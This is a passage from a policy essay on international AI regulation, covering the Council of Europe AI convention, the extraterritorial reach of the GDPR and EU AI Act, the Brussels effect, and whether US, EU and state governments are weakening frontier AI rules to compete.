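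### A convention with few precise duties

Governments have already written one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a risk-based treaty that covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and requires careful consideration of their possible harms. The treaty is a minimum standard in form, but it includes no compute threshold or test that a frontier model must pass, so two countries could comply with very different rules.

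The convention also lets each country choose whether to apply its principles and obligations directly to private developers or deal with the risks from private AI in some other suitable way. Norway has declared that it will do the first, and Ukraine the second. The EU says it will apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act, so the convention may add little to what companies already have to do there.

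The convention was still not in force in late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories at the time, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

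Vague treaties can become more precise. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention began with general duties, and its members later added a separate agreement on cigarette smuggling. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* presents this as an advantage of starting with a framework, but the smuggling agreement took six years to come into force, from 2012 to 2018. A rule about frontier models that took as long might describe technology no longer in use.

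### Do the rules have to be identical?

Grossman and Lai's economic model gives reason to doubt that countries need the same rules. In the model, a richer North and a poorer South trade with each other, and each government chooses how long its patents last. Longer patents encourage invention everywhere but make local consumers pay monopoly prices for longer. Because each government ignores the benefits to foreigners, together they provide too little protection, so an efficient treaty must lengthen patents in at least one country.

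It need not make them equal. An inventor cares about total profits, so a long patent in one market can make up for a short one in the other. Grossman and Lai measure total protection as

*Q* = *M*₁*T*₁ + *M*₂*T*₂

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the sizes of the northern and southern markets. *T* is the present value of receiving one dollar a year until a country's patents expire. For a patent of *τ* years and an interest rate *ρ*, it equals (1 − e^(−*ρτ*))/*ρ*.

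Suppose the North's market has size 3, the South's has size 1 and the efficient total is 40. If *T* is 10 in both countries, the total is 3 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 40. If *T* is 12 in the North and 4 in the South, the total is 3 × 12 + 1 × 4, which is also 40. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, patents last about 14 years in both countries under the first arrangement, and about 18 years in the North and four and a half in the South under the second. Identical rules are therefore not necessary for efficiency. They are not sufficient either, because if *T* were 8 in both countries the total would be only 32.

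The two efficient arrangements reward inventors equally but treat consumers differently. In the second, southerners get cheap copies after four and a half years instead of 14, while northerners wait longer. Grossman and Lai find that, among the efficient combinations in which northern patents are at least as long as southern ones, equal patents are the best for the North and the worst for the South. Unless the North compensates it, the South may even be worse off than without a treaty.

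A minimum standard does not require identical rules, so the result is relevant mainly to how high the minimum should be. In this example, a minimum of four years would leave both efficient arrangements available, while a minimum of 14 years would rule out the one the South prefers.

The case for minimum standards for AI depends heavily on whether strict rules in one country can make up for lax rules in another. Sometimes they can, as when the aim is to reduce total fraud committed with AI and a large reduction in one country may be worth as much as smaller reductions in two.

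A single dangerous model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two countries each have one developer, and each developer's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody tests it and a 1 per cent chance after testing. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2 per cent when both countries require the test and about 11 per cent when only one does. Even if the strict country made its own developer's model perfectly safe, the world would still face a 10 per cent risk from the other.

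Each country that hosts a frontier developer has to reach an adequate level of safety, so Grossman and Lai's finding that countries can compensate for one another does not apply to AI safety. Their finding that equal rules can be inefficient does apply, since two countries with the same useless test are no safer than two with none. Countries can use different procedures if each procedure catches the dangerous models. Countries with no frontier developers could delay building a full inspection service, as long as they did not let an untested developer move in.

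The concern about fairness also applies to AI. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20% from one that earns $100 million. Countries whose companies are trying to catch up may suspect that the leaders want the rules partly for this reason. In Grossman and Lai's model, compensation can leave both sides better off under an efficient treaty. For AI, this could mean cheaper audits for small developers or the access to technology that Stauffacher recommends.

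### Too low, or out of date

A treaty that needs everyone's consent tends to be only as strict as the least willing government will accept. A weak rule can still be worth having if harm falls steadily as rules get stricter. Suppose countries A and B could agree only on a rule half as strict as the original one, and each country's compliance cost it 0.5 and prevented 1.5 in harm to each of the two countries. Both would end with 2.5, compared with 0 if both were lax and 5 under the full rule. But a safety rule that is half as strict may not prevent half the harm. A cheap test that misses the dangerous ability might prevent none of it, while giving governments and the public false confidence.

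Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries if necessary, and allowing like-minded countries to keep stricter rules alongside a worldwide standard. The most reluctant government would then have no veto, but the stricter countries would again face competition from those that met only the minimum standard.

The other danger is that the rules will be hard to update. Article 71 of TRIPS has a simplified procedure for raising the level of protection, but it applies only after every WTO member has accepted the higher level in another agreement, and it also requires consensus. That may be tolerable for patents, but a compute threshold can become obsolete much faster, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. If their methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations today would need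 less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. A treaty that still set its threshold at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

A common solution is to put the lasting duties in the treaty and the technical details in an annex that is easier to change. The treaty might require governments to license models above a threshold, and the annex would set the number. Members could agree in advance that an expert committee's revisions would take effect unless enough governments objected. Miotti and Wasil propose that countries meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while Heim and Koessler think revisions might be needed every couple of months. Stauffacher would give the job to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

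Legislatures may dislike being bound by numbers they have not approved, and officials who can quickly tighten an annex can also loosen it under pressure from developers. TRIPS barred developing countries from weakening their laws during the transition, and an AI treaty could similarly make it harder to relax a standard than to strengthen it. But relaxing a standard would sometimes be sensible, for instance if testers found that a class of models was safer than they had feared.

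The experts would also need to know how efficient the latest training methods are, which developers treat as a trade secret and governments may treat as a matter of national security. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could partly get around this secrecy by comparing how much computing developers used with their models' scores on standard tests, which would let them estimate efficiency without learning the methods themselves.

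## The case for extraterritorial reach

### How the GDPR reaches foreign companies

An AI treaty would need the consent of the governments whose developers it restrains, above all the United States and China. The GDPR reaches foreign companies without their governments' consent. Article 3 covers any organisation with an establishment in the EU, even if it handles the data elsewhere. It also covers organisations outside the EU that serve or monitor people there, whether or not they charge for the service. A shop in Chile probably falls under the GDPR if it quotes prices in euros and delivers to Antwerp, but not merely because a Belgian can open its website.

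European regulators would struggle to deal with a company that had nobody in Europe. Article 27 therefore requires most such companies to appoint a representative in an EU country that is home to some of the people whose data they handle. Regulators and members of the public can contact the representative, but the company remains liable. Companies that handle personal data only occasionally, and at little risk to anyone, do not need a representative.

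For the most serious violations, Article 83 of the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Using worldwide turnover matters most for companies that make only a small share of their sales in the EU. If a company earns €20 billion a year, of which €1 billion comes from the EU, the maximum fine is €800 million. A fine of 4 per cent of its EU sales would be only €40 million, and the company might find it cheaper to pay that than to change how it handles data.

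Article 45 sets the terms for adequacy decisions, which make it easier for companies to send personal data from the EU to countries with similar privacy law. The European Commission considers whether a country has an independent regulator, whether people can enforce their rights and how easily the security services can access the data. Without a favourable decision, companies usually have to rely on special contract terms or other safeguards to send data there. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can withdraw it, so a country that weakened its law could lose the benefit.

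### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has a similar design. Article 2 applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is located. Supplying a model there in the course of business counts even if the company charges nothing, so a commercial developer that offers Europeans an open-weight model can fall under the Act. The Act reaches further for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. It also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that someone uses in the EU. A firm in Singapore that uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer may have to comply even if it sells no software in Europe.

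Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. Developers must document how they trained and tested the model, tell businesses that build on it about its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities have a high enough impact, which Article 51 presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate other models itself. Under Article 55, developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and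 reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack.

Before releasing a model in the EU, a foreign developer must appoint a representative there under Article 54. The representative checks that the developer has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The GDPR does not require representatives to report on the companies that appoint them.

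The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that ignores such a request or breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act covers much less of the work inside the laboratory. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A developer that trained a model in California and used it only there, for its own research, would probably have no obligations under the Act. This is less clear if the developer intends to sell the model in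 Europe later, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise during training and Article 55 mentions risks that stem from development.

The July 2026 revision of the Act left the threshold, the duties, the fines and the exclusions for research unchanged, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

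The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), strengthened the AI Office in one respect by making it solely responsible for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and letting it inspect the company's premises. But the office can enter only premises in the EU, so a developer with its offices and data centres in California has duties under European law but doesn't have to admit European inspectors.

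### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also applies to conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Foreign companies whose revenue or number of Korean users exceeds certain thresholds must appoint a local representative. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to accidents.

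| | GDPR | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Connection that brings in a foreign company** | Serving or monitoring people in the EU | Placing a model on the EU market | Effect on the Korean market or users |
| **Local representative** | Yes, except for occasional low-risk use of data | Yes, except for open models without systemic risk | Yes, for larger companies |
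| **Compute threshold for extra duties** | None | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| **Maximum fine** | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| **Benefit for countries with similar law** | Easier data transfers | None | None |

A developer with €20 billion in revenue risks a fine of up to €600 million under the AI Act, but Korea's maximum fine for a violation would be negligible for a company that size. The Korean government has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A company might still comply to stay on good terms with the government and its Korean customers, but Korea relies much more on goodwill than the EU does.

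### Why a company might follow EU rules everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when companies apply the rules worldwide although only the EU requires them, and de jure when other countries copy the rules into their own law.

Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels effect. The EU's market must be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The EU must also have the regulatory capacity to write workable rules and enforce them. Its standards must be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would have nothing to change. The rules must apply to "inelastic" targets, meaning ones that cannot easily move away. A bank can move its traders to Singapore to avoid a financial rule, but the EU's 450 million consumers will mostly stay, so a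 rule about what companies may sell them is harder to avoid. Finally, the product must be "non-divisible", meaning that it is costly to make separate versions for different markets, so companies prefer to make a single one.

An example with invented numbers shows how market size and the cost of splitting the market affect the outcome. A developer earns 100 in the EU and 400 elsewhere, and making its model comply with EU rules costs 30. Selling the compliant model outside the EU would lose 5 in sales, perhaps because it refuses more requests, while maintaining a second version for those markets would cost 20.

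| Choice | Calculation | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | 400 | 400 |
| Sell two versions | 500 − 30 − 20 | 450 |
| Sell the compliant version everywhere | 500 − 30 − 5 | 465 |

The developer makes the most money by following EU rules everywhere. If a second version cost only 2 to maintain, the developer would make more, 468, by selling the compliant model in the EU and the non-compliant one elsewhere. If compliance cost 110 instead of 30, it would make 385 from a single version and 370 from two, so it would leave the EU and make 400 from its other markets.

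Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's reasoning to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, and tentatively concluded that parts of it would spread in both ways. The draft concentrated on "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or hiring, which accounted for an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They argued that selling a separate version for the EU would be expensive when compliance depended on decisions made early in development, because the company would have to maintain two sets of technology. They thought companies would probably sell compliant medical devices worldwide, but were less confident about credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

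The draft contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, but Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that developers might adapt these models to EU requirements anyway, so that products built on them would comply by default. They also noted that legislators might add duties for general-purpose models, and legislators did so after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, assessed the Act against the five conditions when it was nearly final. They found that the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk met the conditions better than most of the Act did. Few companies can afford to train such models, and many others build on them, so a separate European version would duplicate expensive shared infrastructure. These developers also have little say over which rules apply to them, since that depends on a compute threshold or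 a Commission decision. By contrast, companies that sell AI for a sensitive use can sometimes declare that their own product is not high-risk, without an outside assessment.

Some duties for frontier models are harder to limit to one territory than others. If a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the result is equally informative in every country. Protecting the model's parameters from theft also protects people everywhere. But a developer can easily filter dangerous answers only for European users, or release a model elsewhere before finishing the work required for Europe.

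### Why other governments might copy the rules

Governments may copy an EU law because they think it is well made, or because the EU promotes it in international negotiations or links it to trade. Companies that already follow the law worldwide can make copying easier. In the 2022 Brookings forecast *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, policy researcher Alex Engler gives the example of LinkedIn, whose algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from a single worldwide network of users. Once LinkedIn had adapted them to EU law, it would strongly resist a conflicting law elsewhere but have much less reason to oppose one that matched the EU's.

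Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy parts of the AI Act, because China had adopted many EU-inspired laws before. They thought it would probably leave out protections against the state's own use of AI. They expected little competition from American rules, which were unlikely to be stricter than the EU's. They also didn't expect Chinese rules to spread much through companies' behaviour, since companies often make separate products for China already.

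For general-purpose models, the AI Act offers other countries less than the GDPR does. A government that copied Articles 53 and 55 would not gain easier access to the EU for its developers, because the Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision for these models. Copying might still save the developers some effort if they could use the same documents and tests for both sets of rules.

### Acting without a treaty

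Speed is one of the main advantages of extraterritorial reach. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, soon after the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention. By late October 2026, the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for over a year, while the convention still needed ratifications.

The EU also did not need to persuade the United States or China to take part, whereas a minimum standard for frontier models would do little without them. Extraterritorial reach requires only that American and Chinese developers want European customers. If enough of them do, regulators in a single large market can act while other governments negotiate or refuse to.

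A developer that wants to keep its European customers cannot avoid an extraterritorial rule by moving abroad. A company that leaves Paris for Dubai has the same duties when it offers its model in France, and so do its competitors in San Francisco. A government can therefore adopt a strict rule with less fear of driving away its own developers.

The rules are also easier to update. Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold as training methods improve. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. A treaty could include a similar procedure, but many more governments would have to agree to it in advance.

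When companies apply the rules worldwide, people elsewhere benefit without their governments doing anything. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability while preparing a model for Europe and removes it from every version, people in Kenya are safer too. This free-riding doesn't weaken the rule, because the EU can keep enforcing it whether or not Kenya shares the cost.

People in Kenya have no vote in European elections, and a badly designed EU rule could spread as easily as a good one. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded from this that the quality of EU rules mattered globally, and that governments and companies elsewhere might want to help draft them. If several large markets applied their rules abroad, those rules could also conflict. A developer can satisfy two different testing rules by doing both sets of tests, but if one government demands information that another forbids the developer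 to disclose, the developer may have to leave one of the markets.

### The early doubts

Engler expected the AI Act to have only a limited Brussels effect. He agreed that a factory making robots or medical devices would probably apply EU rules to its whole production, because running two production lines is expensive. But the EU leaves the technical details to European standards bodies that work closely with international ones, so foreign companies and governments would help write the rules. Software is also easier to vary, so a company that builds separate hiring tools for different countries and languages could pay for human oversight only in Europe. Engler did expect websites to tell visitors everywhere when they were talking to a chatbot, but only because adding the notice costs almost nothing.

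He wrote before the Act had rules for general-purpose models, and his reasoning supports those rules more than his conclusion suggests. A frontier model that one company offers worldwide is more like LinkedIn's network than like a hiring tool made for one country.

Almada and Radu worried that countries that copied the AI Act because of the EU's reputation for strictness would also copy a weakness in how it assesses risk. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and adopted the methods of product safety law, which defines risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. This method suits a battery that might catch fire, but it can miss harms to equality or democracy that are hard to measure or that build up from many small wrongs. Almada and Radu also criticised the EU for pushing the Council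 of Europe's convention towards the same approach, when the convention could have made up for what the Act left out.

Their criticism applies less to the worst dangers of frontier models. A model that helps someone make a weapon creates the kind of physical danger that product safety law tries to prevent, although regulators have far less evidence of how likely this is than they have for battery fires.

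Bradford wrote in 2023 that the Brussels effect might extend next to AI. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, disagrees. In experimentalist governance, countries facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and copy what works. Crum thinks this describes AI regulation better than a single standard from Brussels does. He argues that privacy law had long precedents before the internet, whereas regulators are still unsure what harm AI might do. He also says that companies can easily adapt AI applications to different markets, and that the EU's AI Act is hard to copy because it mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the standards for later.

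The point about applications is weaker for frontier models, which few companies build. The EU has also since added some of the detail on larger risks that Crum found missing from the Act. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers can use the code to show that they comply, but the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to make such a code generally valid throughout the EU.

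Those amendments otherwise give some support to Crum's view that the EU is still learning how to regulate AI. The EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Nobody can properly test most of the 2022 forecasts yet, because they concerned these duties. The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes.

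The politics have become less favourable since the first forecasts. Crum describes growing American opposition to EU digital rules under President Trump, and notes that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a joint statement on AI that China signed at the Paris summit in February 2025. South Korea's law is more consistent with the spread that Siegmann and Anderljung predicted, since it also has a compute threshold and requires foreign companies to appoint representatives. But Korea set the threshold ten times higher and kept the fines very small, which is closer to the selective borrowing that Crum expects. The resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because a government that wanted to regulate foreign developers of large models might have chosen both features without the EU's example.

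## Are governments weakening AI rules to compete?

A race to the bottom is hard to observe, because governments rarely admit that they are weakening a safety rule to keep business, and nobody records the rules they decide not to propose. It would still be evidence of a race if governments cut or delayed rules and named rivals as the reason, or if companies moved to avoid a rule or got it weakened by threatening to move. So would a government or company dropping a safeguard because a competitor does without it.

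A government that relaxes its AI rules is in a race to the bottom, in the strict sense, only if it does so for fear of losing business to laxer countries. It might instead relax them to stay ahead of a military rival, because companies lobbied against the cost, or because legislators decided that a rule was badly designed.

### The American push for lighter rules

On 23 January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump had already revoked. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told them to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". It mentions economic competitiveness and national security, but no rival country.

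Trump was more explicit in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that its companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. The order created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

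Congress had already failed twice to override the states. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, according to law professor Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Congress eventually dropped the ban, and another attempt failed that November. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) mentions criticism from both parties and resistance from some governors.

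One state, Colorado, did retreat, but it acted under legal pressure, which is different from competing with a laxer state for business. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

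The proposals in Congress have since become milder. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. They are also behind the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan called for federal law to override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. That would turn the bill from a ceiling on state regulation into a minimum standard. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November.

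### Europe's delay

The European Union's official reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties was that standards and national authorities were not ready. The recitals of the 2026 amending law mention no foreign competitor. Politicians put more weight on competition. When the member states' governments approved the law in June, Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The press release quoting her, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the law to a campaign against red tape that followed Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

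The practical reason is plausible, because without standards companies would have had to guess what the law required. The European Commission estimated that its original proposal would save businesses and public authorities between €297 million and €433 million, which is too little to lure many developers from California. The European Parliament and Council said in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that they would not reduce the level of protection. The Act will eventually require much the same protection as before, but people whom high-risk systems might harm will wait longer for it.

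Legislators also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. The Commission had wanted to end companies' duties to make sure their staff understand AI and to register systems they had decided were not high-risk, but the final law kept softer versions of both. From December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

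In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive warned that the company might leave Europe over the coming AI rules, according to a Reuters report cited by Abiri. The EU still adopted duties for general-purpose models the next year. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching some AI models in Europe because of legal uncertainty. The theory of a race predicts that companies will move their laboratories to countries with laxer rules, which neither company was doing.

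### New duties for frontier developers

While the federal government attacked state regulation, three large states passed laws on frontier models. The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that develop models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report serious incidents to the authorities and publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds and similar duties. Illinois's SB 315 also requires a yearly audit.

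The table draws on CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank. The start dates for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the audit date from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
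| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Usual deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| **Deadline if lives are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Independent audit** | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes | No | Yes |

California was the first state to regulate frontier AI developers, even though it has more to lose than any other state if they leave, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. This suggests that fear of losing developers was not driving policy.

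But the laws are much weaker than their early drafts. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and operators of large computing clusters to check their customers. New York's legislators removed a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk, along with compulsory audits and protection for whistleblowers. CSIS attributes much of this to industry opposition. It also suggests that New York moved towards California's light version once California had settled on it. This resembles Konisky and Woods's finding that states follow laxer competitors more readily than stricter ones. But companies also prefer the same rules in both states, and Illinois later went further than either.

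The surviving duties are a weak test of whether states compete, because developers were already doing much of what the laws require and so had little reason to move. States that were willing to make companies publish safety plans might still back down over a rule that delayed every new model by six months.

The federal government has tightened some controls too. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, to a small group of vetted organisations. The White House then considered requiring a government review before companies released such models, but its June order only set up a voluntary scheme. That month it also used export controls to temporarily block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The administration tightened control out of concern about national security,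 which had also led it to oppose state safety laws.

In September companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the six companies have the same deadline, none has to pay for an audit while its main American competitors go without.

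A developer that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to competitors that continue. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision the Center for AI Safety criticised in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). These commitments are probably the clearest example of a safeguard that disappeared because competitors lacked it, but they were a company's promises rather than a government's rules. Several of Anthropic's main competitors are American, so a federal law could make Anthropic and those competitors pause under the same conditions without a treaty. Two months after dropping the commitments, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, which shows that a company can hold a model back without having promised to, although CSIS points out that no authority could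 have forced it to.

### Four futures for AI regulation

Lancieri and colleagues describe a game in which companies comply with a rule, evade it or leave the market. The outcome depends largely on whether the government regulates at all and whether it tolerates evasion. A country can end up with no regulation, general compliance, partial evasion or a market that some companies have left.

Worldwide, there are again four possible outcomes:

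- **Multiple local regimes.** Each country keeps its own rules and accepts that companies will exploit some of the differences. This works when compliance is cheap and companies do not need a single product for the whole world.
- **Harmonisation.** Governments align their rules through treaties or mutual recognition. Competition authorities did this with merger reviews, because one country's objection could block an expensive international deal.
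- **Unilateral imposition.** One large market's rule becomes the standard elsewhere, which is the Brussels effect. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple switched to them worldwide.
- **Global fragmentation.** Countries insist on separate rules whatever the cost, so companies make different products for each market or abandon some markets altogether.

Strategic fragmentation, the mix of independent action and selective cooperation that Lancieri and colleagues forecast, lies between the first and last of these. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes the choice as a trade-off. If rules differ a little, companies can exploit the gaps, but if governments close the gaps by insisting on complete control, companies lose the savings from offering one product everywhere. Countries with similar interests may therefore form clubs.

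Lancieri and colleagues read Trump's January 2025 order as an invitation to companies to move to the United States. They also thought it would make strict rules elsewhere harder to maintain, and the EU's delay is consistent with that prediction. However, they name no company that moved in response, and the leading American developers were already based there.

The forecast has been less accurate for frontier models. CSIS found that American state laws, the EU's code of practice and companies' own commitments all centre on developers writing and publishing a safety plan, assessing the risks and reducing them, though the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm. CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the similarity, because many of the same experts and companies helped shape the different rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired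 one of the groups that drafted the EU's code.

Governments may agree on rules that are too weak to make AI safe. Lancieri and colleagues warn that companies could persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules, and CSIS describes the shared measures as the minimum that everyone involved would accept.

### Does lighter regulation make a country more secure?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions.

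One assumption behind weakening AI rules to compete is that a lead in AI will last. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Suppose a safety test takes two months and Chinese developers need six months to copy a new American model once they can use it. Skipping the test would bring out both the American model and the copy two months earlier, so the lead would still be six months. If Chinese developers were making progress independently, however, skipping the test would gain the full two months. The argument for weakening the rules therefore depends on how much rivals copy and how much they discover for themselves.

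Another assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri cites research on environmental rules, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is only suggestive, because a test before release might delay an AI developer more than a pollution limit delays a factory. If Abiri is right, governments are racing because of a mistake, and better evidence about the effects of regulation might persuade them to stop without a treaty.

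The last assumption is that moving faster makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks deregulation would expose the country to disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control. A rival's restraint would not protect the country from a dangerous model released by its own developers.

Some arguments for lighter rules would apply even if China had no AI industry, so a government that acts on them is not weakening its rules to compete. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The December 2025 order says that 50 different state regimes are especially hard on start-ups. That complaint also supports a single national rule, which could be strict.

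In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Even a short lead could be valuable if a new model finds weaknesses in software, because the country that has it first can repair its own systems before an enemy attacks them. Abiri's point about copying does not fully answer this, since a few months might be enough. But defenders benefit only if attackers don't get the model at the same time. Anthropic gave defenders that head start with Mythos by restricting its release. Those who make the most sweeping arguments for speed would discard this kind of safeguard.

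### How much of this is a race?

Little of the loosening so far is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, where governments weaken rules to attract or keep companies. American officials often mention China, but they fear that Chinese developers will overtake OpenAI, not that OpenAI will move to Shenzhen. The EU comes closer, since it relaxed its rules partly to help European companies compete, but it also had a practical reason for the delay and left the duties on frontier models unchanged. In the American states, lobbying explains the weaker drafts better than the threat of relocation does. Competition for companies may have had more effect by deterring governments from proposing rules at all, which is where it is hardest to detect.

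The distinction matters because, as in the game between countries A and B, a minimum standard or extraterritorial reach can ease the fear of losing investment, but national treatment cannot.

Companies would lobby against costly rules even if there were only one country. A minimum standard makes it harder for a legislature to give in to this lobbying later, but companies can also lobby the officials who negotiate the standard. Extraterritorial reach gives foreign companies a reason to lobby too, and to ask their own governments for help. National treatment helps a little by stopping a government from exempting a favoured domestic developer while regulating its foreign competitors. Lancieri and colleagues say that the French developer Mistral has partly captured regulators in the EU.

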